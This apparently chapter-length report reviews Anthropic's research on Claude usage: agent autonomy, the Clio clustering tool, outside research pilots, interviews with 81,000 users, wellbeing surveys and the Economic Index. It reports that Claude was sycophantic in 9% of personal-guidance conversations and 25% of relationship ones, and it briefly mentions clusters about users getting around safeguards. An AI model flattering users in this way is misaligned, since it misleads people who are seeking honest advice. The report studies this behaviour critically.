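In February 2026 the team turned to agents, which it defined as AI systems with tools that let them act, for example by running code or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used two sources. The researchers could follow whole work sessions in the programming agent Claude Code. The public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products, covered many more kinds of work, but there the researchers could study only single actions.

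A turn in Claude Code runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. That threshold then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled and people returned from their holidays.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions. The more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concluded that people learn to watch Claude and step in when necessary, instead of approving every action.

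This is plausible, but some of the difference may come from who keeps using the product rather than from what they learn. People who reach 750 sessions presumably like it, while the new users include people who soon give up. Interruptions also don't show that users caught the mistakes that mattered.

Claude rated 998,481 actions from the API. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half. The clusters rated riskiest included stealing access keys, at 6.0 on a ten-point scale, and retrieving patients' medical records, at 4.4. Anthropic thought many of the apparent thefts were security tests but could not confirm this from the data.

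The figure for human involvement is probably too high. Staff checked Claude's ratings by hand and found that when Claude reported no human involvement, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes reported involvement when there was none.

Anthropic argued that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. It pointed to METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, but acknowledged that this estimate was not directly comparable with turn length. A fast model may finish such a task in minutes, so short turns do not show that users are holding it back. Users also have good reason to keep checking a model that fails at such tasks half the time.

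The report advised governments not to require human approval of every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily improving safety. Such a rule would also make Anthropic's own agents less attractive to customers. The advice may still be right, but the evidence for it comes mostly from programming, where it is unusually easy to test whether the work is correct. The economists later studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Anthropic reported that people made most of the decisions about what to do but few of the decisions about how to do it.

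### From a conversation to a published number

The autonomy report includes a table of reasons people interrupt Claude Code. Suppose a programmer asks Claude to repair a failing test. Four minutes later Claude is still trying to reach a database, so the programmer stops it and tells it that the database moved to a new server last week. That interruption could be counted in the table.

| Step | What happens to the interruption | Where an error could enter |
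|---|---|---|
| Sample | It becomes one of 500,000 interruptions in the study. | Claude Code users are mostly programmers, so the result may not fit other work. |
| Read | Claude reads the session and notes that the user supplied missing information. | Claude could decide that the user had become impatient. |
| Group | Software puts the note with similar ones. | A note that mentions both the server and the delay could go in either group. |
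| Name | Researchers merge related groups and edit their names. | A broad name can hide differences between the cases. |
| Count | It adds one to "missing technical context or corrections", which has 32% of the total. | The five published reasons add up to 68%, so the table omits almost a third of interruptions. |

The second step is the most important, because a larger sample makes the figures more precise but does not correct a consistent misreading. If Claude mistook one in ten of the cases in the 32% for impatience, that share would fall to about 29%, and the share for Claude being slow or excessive would rise from 17% to about 20%, even with 500,000 interruptions.

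Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes some common misreadings in its guidance for outside researchers. Claude answers whatever question it gets, even if the conversation contains no answer. If asked about a user's attitude to running, it might decide that someone looking for book recommendations dislikes exercise, and if asked what went wrong in a conversation, it will find something. The instructions for naming clusters also slightly favour names that clearly describe harm, so a cluster can sound worse than the conversations in it. The disempowerment study partly avoided these problems by letting Claude answer "none".

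For an earlier study, Anthropic compared some of Claude's answers with human judgements on conversations that users had agreed to share, for example by sending feedback. Those users may not be typical, though, and most conversations are never checked this way.

Better labelling would still leave large gaps. All the data come from Anthropic's customers, who program more than the general public and may use Claude differently from how others use ChatGPT. The disempowerment study looked at each conversation separately, so it could not follow a person who became dependent over several months. Clio removes rare topics by design, so it would miss a single disastrous conversation. It also cannot show whether someone took the job, sent the message or ended the relationship. The team has to ask people about that, which is one use of its later interviews with 81,000 people.

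### Letting outsiders choose the questions

Academic review offers some outside scrutiny. The conference COLM published the 2025 values paper, and ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted *Who's in Charge?* in 2026. Sharma and colleagues also published their instructions to Claude so other AI companies could repeat the study on their own users. But reviewers cannot see the conversations, and Anthropic chose the questions.

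The team tried to address the second problem with a pilot programme. In February 2026, shortly before the merger, it began working with three outside groups: Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford University's Human Information Processing Lab and METR. Each group designed its own study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May, and the team published the results in August. Anthropic said in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that it believed this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data.

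**Stanford** studied how people divide work with Claude. In more than half of the conversations, people delegated work that affected others or was hard to undo, especially when they wanted legal or financial guidance. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly delegate low-stakes tasks. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. Misunderstandings were common but often useful, because they made people clarify what they wanted.

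**Oxford** looked at how users seemed to feel. Users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, and they pushed back when it refused or disagreed. These are correlations, so cheerful users may bring out a warmer Claude. The patterns of absorption, frustration and enjoyment resembled those in a study of ordinary internet browsing.

METR estimated how much time Claude Code saves by comparing the time people spent on tasks with Claude's guesses at how long the same work would have taken without AI. Newer models seemed to save considerably more time than older ones. METR tested the guesses against known times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated, but the guesses could still be consistently too high, which would exaggerate the savings.

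These were early results, in Anthropic's summary. Oxford and METR had not finished their own reports when it appeared.

Under the agreements, Anthropic could review the groups' work only for privacy, confidential company information, details that could help people misuse Claude, and accuracy. The groups were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic requested some corrections to their descriptions of its tool but said the conclusions were the groups' own. It also published the data the groups had received, so anyone can reanalyse the totals.

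The groups received the names, descriptions and sizes of clusters after Anthropic's staff had reviewed them. None of the groups saw a conversation or ran the tool on Claude data themselves. The staff altered or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of each group's clusters, mainly those describing how users got around safeguards, and gave the reasons. They also withheld all answers to one of Oxford's questions because they strongly suspected that its wording had produced misleading results.

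That decision may well have been right, but Oxford could not check it against the conversations. Anthropic's researchers can rewrite a question many times over several weeks, but the outside groups had to test theirs on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, because each new set of Claude results needed a privacy review. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's conversations do, and some questions that worked well there gave misleading results with Claude's users.

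The samples also excluded business customers and, for Claude Code, anyone who had not agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Anthropic chose the three groups, partly because it already knew and trusted them.

Anthropic keeps the conversations closed mainly to protect users' privacy. It gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits and the clusters it planned to publish, and asked them to try to identify users. They could not, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) extracted private details from artificial medical chats in a local copy of Clio, and disputes that the Imperial test rules out such a leak. Anthropic considers an attack on the real system possible but too difficult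 to be worth the effort.

The pilot therefore only partly resolves the objection that outsiders cannot check this research. Outsiders can now ask questions that Anthropic might not have asked and publish the answers, but they still cannot check whether Claude read a conversation correctly. Anthropic could let a few outside researchers read a sample of conversations, only from users who had given permission, and compare their own labels with Claude's. Anthropic already makes this comparison internally.

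## Societal Impacts: interviews with 81,000 Claude users

Conversation logs don't record what happens after a chat ends, and Clark acknowledged this gap when the Institute launched. He told Field that Anthropic's researchers had studied the types of conversations people have with Claude and measured how persuasive or sycophantic it is, but had spent less time talking to users about their experiences. He compared AI with social media, whose effects on society went well beyond what happened on the platforms. He said the Institute would do large-scale social science research and use Claude to interview people.

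Societal Impacts used Claude to interview more than 80,000 Claude users in December 2025, three months before the merger, and published the results on 18 March 2026, a week after it. The study appeared under the Institute, but it shows what the team could do before the merger.

### The pilot with 1,250 professionals

Anthropic (2025) introduced the tool, Anthropic Interviewer, on 4 December with the results of a pilot. It is a version of Claude with special instructions. Claude drafts questions to fit the researchers' goals, and the researchers edit them. Claude then holds a written interview of 10 to 15 minutes, following the plan but adapting its follow-up questions to the answers. Finally, a researcher and Claude analyse the transcripts together, while a separate AI tool groups recurring themes and counts how many people raised each one.

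Anthropic found the 1,250 participants through crowdwork platforms, where people do small online tasks, but all of them had another main job. There were 1,000 people in the general sample, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative professions. In the general sample, 86% said AI saved them time, but 55% were anxious about its effect on their future and 69% mentioned a stigma around using it at work. One fact-checker had kept quiet when a colleague said they hated AI. Among the scientists, 91% wanted more help from AI, but in 79% of their interviews the main obstacle was a lack of trust in its answers.

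In the pilot, about 65% of participants said they mainly worked through tasks together with AI, but only 47% of tasks in Anthropic's conversation data fitted that description. People may edit Claude's answers after the chat ends, or they may think of themselves as more involved than they are. The two figures also need not match, because one is a share of people and the other is a share of tasks. Even so, the difference is a good reason not to treat interview answers as a record of behavior.

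Anthropic published all the pilot transcripts with the participants' consent, so outsiders can reanalyse them. For the larger study it published selected quotations, which aren't enough to recalculate the percentages.

### How Claude interviewed its users

For the larger study, a pop-up on Claude.ai invited people to an interview, which was open for a week to anyone whose free, Pro or Max account was at least two weeks old. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Saffron Huang, who had also led the study of the values in Claude's answers, led the project.

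*What do you want from AI?*, an essay in the newsletter Hybrid Horizons, lists the four main questions. Claude asked people what they had last used AI for, what they would have it do if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that wish, and whether it could develop in ways that went against their wish or values.

The follow-up questions affected the results. In *anthropic research subject #80,508*, a participant posted the transcript of their own interview. They wished for help with research, organising and planning, and Claude asked what having AI handle all this would free them to do. Many people also started with productivity and mentioned family or leisure only when Claude asked what they hoped to gain from it. Anthropic treated the later answer as the underlying hope. That may be right, but asking what AI would free someone to do also invites them to talk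 about free time.

Claude then sorted the answers, assigning each person one main hope and any number of concerns, and rated each person's overall attitude to AI on a seven-point scale. It also picked out quotations, which staff checked for identifying details. A small team could not have read this much material in 70 languages. But, as in the values study, Claude's ratings may not be consistent across languages, which would make the regional comparisons less reliable.

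### What people wanted and feared

| Rank | Main hope | Share | Concern | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doing better, more meaningful work | 18.8% | Unreliable answers | 26.7% |
| 2 | Personal growth or wellbeing | 13.7% | Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| 3 | Help organising daily life | 13.5% | Loss of human autonomy | 21.9% |
| 4 | More free time | 11.1% | Loss of thinking skills | 16.3% |
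| 5 | Financial independence | 9.7% | Weak laws and oversight | 14.7% |

Most people whose main hope for AI concerned work wanted it to take over routine tasks so they could concentrate on harder ones. Anthropic estimated that about a third of hopes across all categories were for more time, money or mental space. A respondent in Germany said AI should be doing the housework so people could paint and write poetry, and complained that the reverse was happening.

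When Claude asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards their wish, 81% said yes, most often by making them more productive.

People raised 2.3 concerns on average, and about 11% had none. Worry about jobs and the economy was the best predictor of a person's overall attitude to AI. Existential risk, such as AI that people can no longer control, was mentioned by 6.7%, while 11.7% worried that developers restrict AI too much.

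These percentages depend on how Anthropic counted. About 27% named unreliability when asked about their concerns, but 37% complained about it somewhere in the interview.

### Hopes and fears in the same person

Anthropic also compared five benefits with their most closely related harms. It counted everyone who discussed either one at any point in the interview and noted whether they spoke from experience, which could include seeing it happen to someone else.

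| Benefit | Mentioned | Experienced | Related harm | Mentioned | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 33% | 30% | Loss of thinking skills | 17% | 8% |
| Better decisions | 22% | 19% | Unreliable answers | 37% | 29% |
| Emotional support | 16% | 13% | Emotional dependence | 12% | 5% |
| Saving time | 50% | 37% | Wasted time or a faster pace of work | 18% | 17% |
| Economic opportunity | 28% | 19% | Loss of work | 18% | 4% |

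For four of the five pairs, people who mentioned the benefit were more likely to be speaking from experience than people who mentioned the harm. The exception was time, where nearly everyone who said AI wasted their time or made them work faster had experienced it, while a quarter of those who mentioned saving time had not yet experienced it.

Anthropic concluded that AI's optimists and pessimists are often the same people. Its strongest example was emotional support. People who valued it were three times as likely as average to fear becoming dependent. One South Korean user turned to Claude when a friendship became strained, and later regretted it because the friendship ended.

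Most people who valued AI's emotional support did not mention dependence, so "three times as likely" makes the overlap sound more common than it was. About 22% of people mentioned either emotional support or dependence, and the figures in the table imply that only about 6% mentioned both.

The order of the questions probably strengthened the link, since Claude asked for a hope and then asked what would go against it. Anthropic acknowledged this but argued that such an effect would be about the same for all five pairs. The overlap actually ranged from 1.6 to 3 times what chance would produce. This variation is good evidence that question order was not the only cause, but it doesn't show how much of the overlap the order explains. Talkative people also had more chances to mention both sides of any pair.

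*What do you want from AI?* also reports a result from the study's appendix. The correlation between benefits and harms was 0.20 among people speaking from experience and 0.07 among those speculating. The essay concludes that people discover the harms of AI by using it. This is plausible, but people who use AI more may simply have more to say about both its benefits and its harms.

Differences between occupations are also hard to interpret. Among tradespeople, 45% had experienced AI's benefits for learning and only 4% had seen anyone's thinking skills decline. More than half of students reported the same benefits, but 16% of students and 24% of teachers had noticed a decline. Anthropic suggested that AI helps most when people choose to learn, and is more likely to become a shortcut in schools and universities. But some of the gap could exist because teachers see many people learn, while tradespeople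 who study alone see only themselves.

### Differences between regions

Claude rated 67% of interviewees worldwide as positive about AI, and at least 60% in every country. Interviewees in poorer regions were generally more positive and less worried about jobs.

| Region | Interviews (approx.) | Not positive about AI | Worried about jobs and the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 15,000 | 35.6% | 22.5% |
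| North America | 23,000 | 34.5% | 24.6% |
| East Asia | 10,000 | 34.5% | 21.9% |
| South Asia | 5,000 | 30.8% | 21.5% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8,000 | 26.3% | 18.5% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,000 | 24.2% | 18.2% |

The third column in Anthropic's chart, labeled "negative sentiment", seems to include people who were neutral. Its worldwide average is 33%, which is everyone outside the positive 67%.

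Hopes also differed by region. Learning was the main hope of 13% of interviewees in South Asia, compared with 8% worldwide. Starting a business was a more common hope in Africa, Latin America and much of Asia, where people described AI as a way around a lack of funding or staff. In North America and Oceania, more people wanted help managing daily life. East Asia had the highest shares for personal growth (19%) and financial independence (15%).

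North Americans were more likely than average to worry about weak laws and oversight (18%), and Western Europeans about surveillance and privacy (17%). Only 7% of East Asians mentioned surveillance, but 18% feared losing thinking skills.

Anthropic offered several explanations for the optimism in poorer regions. Claude's users there may be unusually enthusiastic early adopters, people may see new technology as a way to get ahead, and AI may not yet have affected many local jobs. If the first explanation is right, the regional gap partly reflects who uses Claude. Nearly half of the interviews came from North America and Western Europe, while fewer than 1,000 came from Central Asia, for which Anthropic reported separate percentages.

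### Who answered, and who asked

Anthropic warned that the participants were active users who had already found enough value in AI to keep using it, and that Claude had asked about their hopes first. Kirchner made the same point about the sample in *AI Use*, written for the German technology site heise, but added that the participants at least knew the technology they were talking about.

The choice of sample matters most for the favorable results. People who found AI useless would probably have stopped using Claude before December and never seen the pop-up, so the 81% who reported progress towards their wish does not represent the public. The public is also less trusting of AI companies. In a separate Anthropic survey of Americans, only 15% trusted them to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The question was different, but a study of Claude users alone could easily miss that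 distrust.

The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* pointed out that the interviewer was a product of the company running the study. It said Anthropic's claim to have run the largest qualitative study ever was plausible, but cautioned against comparing short chats about AI with earlier projects such as the USC Shoah Foundation's archive of genocide testimonies.

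Being interviewed by Claude may have made some people kinder about AI than they would have been to a neutral interviewer. It may have made others more open, because admitting something embarrassing to a machine carries little social risk. Anthropic's researchers had not expected so many deep and personal answers. A reader who had run large studies inside other products commented on the Hybrid Horizons essay that simple open-ended questions had produced equally personal answers in those studies, so Anthropic was overstating the effect of the conversation. Anthropic could test this by giving a random group of users the same questions on an ordinary form.

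The study is therefore most useful for showing the range of hopes and fears among Claude's users, including some the team might not have thought to ask about. Its percentages describe only the people who answered. Anthropic has since used the same interviews to study how much more productive AI makes people in different occupations.

### Personal guidance, dependence and wellbeing

The team went back to conversation logs for its next large study of personal use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, published on 30 April 2026, found that people asked for advice on what to do in their own lives in about 6% of conversations. Claude was sycophantic, or too ready to agree or praise, in 9% of these conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. Relationships made up 12% of the requests but accounted for about a third of the sycophantic answers.

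Claude gave in more often when users pushed back, so the researchers wrote artificial conversations based on common kinds of pushback and used them to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. In a test on difficult real conversations, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic could not say how much the new training data contributed, since much else had changed between the models. Claude did the grading in both the training and the test, so the new model may have partly learned what a Claude grader scores highly.

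Clark had told Field that the Institute would study emotional dependence on AI. The Decoder reported that, of the conversations Sharma and colleagues had already analysed before the merger, about 1 in 1,200 showed emotional attachment to Claude and 1 in 2,500 showed dependency.

For Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published on 2 December, the team asked people directly about their AI use. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic surveyed 2,192 users in March and 624 of them again in September, and compared their answers with their usage data. In March, 69% said they could easily go a day without AI if they wanted to, according to *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026) from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). More than a third sometimes used it out of habit rather than need.

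The main result was that wellbeing was more closely related to how people used AI than to how much they used Claude. People who used AI deliberately and felt in control of their use tended to report higher wellbeing on all four measures: life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships. This does not show that deliberate use makes people happier, since people who feel in control of their lives may also feel in control of their AI use. The comparison also favours the survey questions, because a good mood may lead someone to answer all of them positively but does not alter the hours of use Anthropic recorded.

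Between March and September, only people's sense of their own capability fell significantly, from an average of 4.21 to 4.12. The drop was about three times as large among 18- to 24-year-olds, and a quarter of that age group said that AI had weakened one of their skills, compared with 7% of people aged 45 or over. But *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), points out that people who had used Claude more did not lose more confidence. Fewer than a third of the original participants answered the second survey, and all of them used Claude, so the study cannot separate AI's effect on young people's confidence from other influences.

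## Economic Research: the Anthropic Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index sorts people's conversations with Claude by the jobs they resemble. It uses Clio, the tool from Societal Impacts that groups conversations without showing them to researchers. Anthropic has published six editions since February 2025. Its economists have also used Claude conversations to estimate how much AI could add to economic growth, and in April 2026 they started a monthly survey to learn what the conversations don't show.

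### From a chat to an occupation

Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks, because a machine may take over some of them and leave the rest. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to Claude in the Index's first edition, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*. They took their list of tasks from O*NET, a US Labor Department database that describes nearly 20,000 tasks and links each to one or more occupations.

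Suppose someone pastes a Python script into Claude and asks why it gives an error. Claude suggests a fix, and the user runs the script and comes back with a different error. If this chat is in the sample, it counts towards an occupation as follows:

1. A small Claude model decides whether the chat could involve an occupational task. Fixing a script does, so the chat stays in.
2. Claude looks for the O*NET task that fits best. The full list is too long to read at once, so it chooses one of 12 broad areas, then a narrower group, and finally a single task, in this case modifying software to correct errors.
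3. Software adds up the chats for each task. It leaves out tasks with fewer than 15 conversations or five accounts.
4. If several occupations share a task, each gets an equal part of the total.
5. Separately, Claude labels how the user worked with it.

Anthropic (2026) reports that correcting software errors made up 6% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025, or 60,000 in a sample of a million. If three occupations shared this task, each would get 20,000 conversations, including a third of the chat about the script. An occupation with another 10,000 conversations from its other tasks would have 30,000 in total, or 3% of the sample.

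The label in the last step is either automation, which means handing a task to Claude, or augmentation, which means working through it with Claude. Automation covers giving an instruction and taking the result, as well as reporting errors back until the result works. Augmentation covers refining something with Claude, learning about a subject, and asking Claude to check one's work.

The chat about the script counts as automation even though the user tested every fix. So does a chat in which someone asks for a letter, then spends an hour rewriting it elsewhere. The label describes only what happens in the chat window, which may be a small part of the work.

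Handa and colleagues checked 150 of Claude's task choices by hand and found 86% acceptable at the most detailed level. In a similar check of how people worked with Claude, 90.7% of conversations had the best label. This is accurate enough for comparing broad kinds of work, but less reliable for rare tasks, where a few wrong matches could make up much of the count.

### Work shared with Societal Impacts

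The two teams worked closely together before the merger, as the author lists show. All five core contributors to the first edition, Kunal Handa, Alex Tamkin, Miles McCain, Saffron Huang and Esin Durmus, had also co-written the Clio paper. Ganguli gave detailed guidance on both. None of the economists who now lead the Index was an author, although the acknowledgements thank Anton Korinek, who joined the Institute a year later, for comments.

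The economists took over gradually. Tamkin, from the original Index group, and McCrory, the company's head of economics, wrote *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). Ruth Appel, Maxim Massenkoff and McCrory led the January 2026 edition, with Tamkin and McCain among the other authors. In the edition of 24 March 2026, published two weeks after the merger, Tamkin and McCain had moved to the acknowledgements, alongside Handa and Ganguli.

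The merger joined two teams that had shared a tool and a dataset for more than a year. By then, the economists had learned to produce the Index largely by themselves.

### Six editions

| Edition | What Anthropic added | Main number |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Tasks, occupations, automation and augmentation | 37.2% of conversations matched computing and mathematical jobs |
| March 2025 | New data after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Computing share peaked at 40% |
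| September 2025 | Countries, US states and business use | Automation overtook augmentation, 49% to 47% |
| January 2026 | Difficulty, skills, purpose, autonomy and success | Augmentation back in front, 52% to 45% |
| March 2026 | Experience with Claude | Longer-standing users succeeded about 4 percentage points more often, after adjustments |
| June 2026 | Daily sampling, types of output and survey results | 93% of conversations produced an identifiable output |

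The June edition is the latest, and Anthropic says it last updated the Index's data page on 26 June. The first edition reported a split of 57% augmentation and 43% automation. The most recent overall figures, from November 2025, are 52% augmentation and 45% automation. Augmentation then rose slightly in February 2026.

Anthropic has revised its reading of this trend more than once. In August 2025 automation overtook augmentation, which suggested that people were quickly learning to hand over whole tasks. Three months later augmentation was ahead again. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as memory and file creation, might have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. It now thinks there is a slower trend towards automation, which the August figures exaggerated. Each edition before June used samples from only about a week, so a holiday or a new feature could easily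 affect the result.

Programming is also hard to track. Computing tasks fell from 40% of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November, and were at 35% in February 2026. Over the same period, programmers were moving to Claude Code and the API, where computing made up nearly half of the traffic in November. The Claude.ai figures alone could therefore wrongly suggest that people were using Claude less for programming.

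**Countries.** The September 2025 edition introduced the AI Usage Index, which divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A value of 1 means the two shares are equal. Anthropic reported values of 4.6 for Singapore, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Richer countries generally used Claude more. Anthropic also reported that the United States had the largest share of total use, at 21.6%.

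India ranks high in total Claude use but low in use per person. Anthropic's *India Country Brief* (2026) put India second in the world, with 5.8% of all use. A month later, Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage* (2026) reported that India was 98th of 116 countries when Anthropic adjusted for population.

Rankings have also changed quickly. In data from February 2026, Anthropic ranked Australia seventh in Claude usage per person, with a value of 4.1. *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reported that Australia ranked first in the June edition, with a value above six. Anthropic had changed its sampling since the February data, so some of the increase may come from the new method.

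Within the United States, use was spreading to states that had used Claude less. In January Anthropic estimated that all states would reach similar levels of use per person in two to five years. In March, after one more round of data, it changed this to five to nine years. Anthropic had warned in January that the first estimate relied on a change over just three months.

**Difficulty and success.** For the January 2026 edition, Claude answered a longer list of questions about each conversation, including how long the task would take a person, how much education the user's message and Claude's reply reflected, how much Claude decided for itself, whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use, and whether Claude succeeded. Anthropic calls these five groups of measures "economic primitives".

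Claude succeeded less often at tasks that would take people longer. An unofficial summary, *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), gives a success rate of 66% for tasks that need a college education. Claude judged its own success from transcripts, which often end before the user has tried the answer. A conversation with a polite user who discovers a mistake the next day would probably count as a success.

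**Learning curves.** In March 2026 the economists asked whether people get better at using Claude. Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The gap was about 3 points for people doing the same kind of task, and about 4 after also adjusting for the model, purpose and country.

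Practice may explain this, but Anthropic acknowledged that early users may have been more technical to begin with, and that early users who found Claude useless had had more time to leave. Anthropic could better test whether practice is the cause by following the same people over time.

The people who had used Claude longer also worked with it more collaboratively, contrary to Anthropic's earlier guess that experienced users would automate more. But Societal Impacts had found that experienced Claude Code users approved fewer steps by hand. People may learn to delegate programming, where they can test the result, while staying more involved in other work.

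The same edition showed people using Claude more for everyday purposes. Personal use rose from 35% of conversations in November to 42% in February, while the share of conversations devoted to the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19%. The average US wage for the tasks people brought to Claude.ai dropped from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour, partly because more people were asking about topics such as sports results and the weather.

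By June 2026, many people were using Claude for long tasks in Claude Code or Cowork, a product for delegating work outside programming. Anthropic therefore started to record what each session produced (Anthropic, 2026). In chat and Cowork, the most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%).

The product people used made a large difference to how they worked. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article involved 13 rounds of discussion, while the median Claude Code session for the same task had a single instruction from the user. Claude Code sessions gave Claude more autonomy even when the model was the same. A rise in automation can therefore result from people switching products, without any change in what the model can do.

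Daily sampling showed that personal use rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, requests for recipes peaked at 6 p.m., and tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. These patterns are unsurprising, which is some evidence that Claude sorts broad topics sensibly.

### From minutes saved to economic growth

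In November 2025 Anthropic used 100,000 Claude.ai conversations to try to measure how much work Claude replaces, which a count of conversations does not show. Claude estimated how long a competent professional would have needed for each task without AI, and how long the user had spent on it with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 1.4 hours without AI, and Claude reduced the time by about 80%.

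The researchers then combined the tasks into one figure for the US economy, using a standard result in economics called Hulten's theorem. It gives more weight to savings on work that accounts for more of the economy. In simplified form:

gain from a task = its share of all US wages × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI)

Claude estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. Suppose that programmers received 1% of all US wages and that AI cut the time for this task by 80%, making it five times as fast. The natural logarithm (ln) of five is about 1.61, so this task alone would raise US labour productivity by 0.23 × 0.01 × 1.61, or about 0.37%.

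Anthropic counted tasks that did not appear in the data as zero, added up the gains from the rest, and assumed that the total would arrive over ten years. It estimated an extra 1.8 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year, which would roughly double the recent rate. Software developers contributed 19% of the increase.

The estimate depends most on the assumption of universal adoption. It applies the savings from conversations people chose to have with Claude to everyone in the country who does the same task, every time they do it. If AI reached only half of that work, the figure would fall to about 0.9 points. People also presumably bring Claude the cases where they expect it to help, so savings may be smaller in the cases they handle themselves.

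The 80% figure is doubtful too. It leaves out time spent checking or correcting Claude's work after the chat, and Anthropic noted that controlled trials had usually found smaller savings: 56%, 40%, 26%, 14% and, in one case, a loss of time. If AI cut the time for every task by 40%, the same formula would give roughly 0.6 percentage points a year.

Anthropic tested Claude's estimates of how long work takes without AI on 1,000 real software tasks. The rank correlation between Claude's estimates and the actual times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. This is respectable, since Claude saw only a title and a short description. But Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones, and the test covered only software. The test also did not check Claude's estimates of how long people spent with AI, which the savings depend on just as much.

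TIME called the method unorthodox and advised readers to treat the numbers with great caution. Anthropic presented the result as an exercise based on current models and usage, not a forecast. It expected AI to keep improving, which would make the figure too low in the long run.

In January 2026 the economists tested two common criticisms of their estimate. Multiplying each time saving by Claude's success rate reduced it from 1.8 points to 1.2 for Claude.ai and 1.0 for the API. The second criticism was that bottlenecks limit the total gain. For example, a teacher who prepares lessons faster still has to spend the same hours in the classroom. When they assumed tasks were hard to substitute for one another, the estimate fell to between 0.7 and 0.9 points. With both corrections it was 0.8 for Claude.ai and 0.6 for the API.

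These tests make the estimate more credible as a range than as a single number. A footnote to the same report shows that the estimate also depends heavily on which tasks the researchers count. With a new sample of a million conversations, counting every task with at least 15 conversations would have produced about 5 points a year. Anthropic counted only tasks with at least 200 and said it chose this limit because it reproduced the earlier result of 1.8, so the match between the two samples is not independent confirmation.

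METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used Anthropic's definition of time savings, the estimated time without AI divided by the time with it, and calculated the ratio for each person each day. This avoids extrapolating from individual users to the whole economy, the step that introduces most of the uncertainty.

### One company's users

The most obvious objection to the Index is that it covers only people who use Claude, and people use ChatGPT differently. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT*, which Hitzig co-wrote before joining the Institute, was published in September 2025. It found that programming made up only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages and that by June 2025 about 73% of messages had nothing to do with work. On Claude.ai, by contrast, computing tasks made up 35% of conversations in February 2026, and personal use and coursework together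 made up only 54%.

The two studies are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI counted messages while Anthropic counts conversations, the dates differ, and each company used its own categories. But differences in counting alone can't explain a gap as large as the one for programming. The Index describes how an unusually technical group uses AI, so a government that used it to plan for the whole workforce would overestimate the importance of programming.

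Anthropic has always acknowledged this limit, and adding API data extended its coverage to companies as well as individuals. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Study Tracks AI Adoption Across Countries, Industries* (2025) reported that companies preferred automated uses to collaborative ones. The data still covers only Anthropic's customers. The best remedy would be for several AI companies to publish figures using the same definitions.

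### Tasks and jobs

A conversation about a task may not come from someone who does that job. Handa and colleagues gave the example of a person planning their own meals, whose conversation counts towards dietitians. In the first edition, about 23% of conversations were not for work, even after the first step had removed irrelevant ones. Since January 2026, Anthropic has separated work from study and personal use, which largely solves this problem in editions that report the split.

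Predicting an occupation's future from its tasks is harder. Claude handled only two of the nine tasks O*NET lists for data entry workers, but one of them takes up most of their day and Claude does it well. For microbiologists, it handled half of the tasks, but not the laboratory work that takes most of their time. The January edition therefore weighted tasks by the time they take and Claude's success at them, which moved data entry workers close to the top of the list.

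The effect on a job also depends on which tasks remain for people. If Claude took over everything it already does for travel agents, they would no longer plan complicated trips but would still print tickets and collect payments. Property managers, by contrast, would lose bookkeeping and keep negotiations. On average, the tasks Claude handles need more education than the others, so Anthropic concluded that removing them would make jobs less skilled.

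That conclusion depends on jobs otherwise staying the same. O*NET is a fixed list of American tasks, so it cannot show new kinds of work or how an employer might rearrange existing tasks. The economists later used their data to build a measure called observed exposure and compared it with unemployment, which brings them closer to measuring what happens to workers.

### Usage and value

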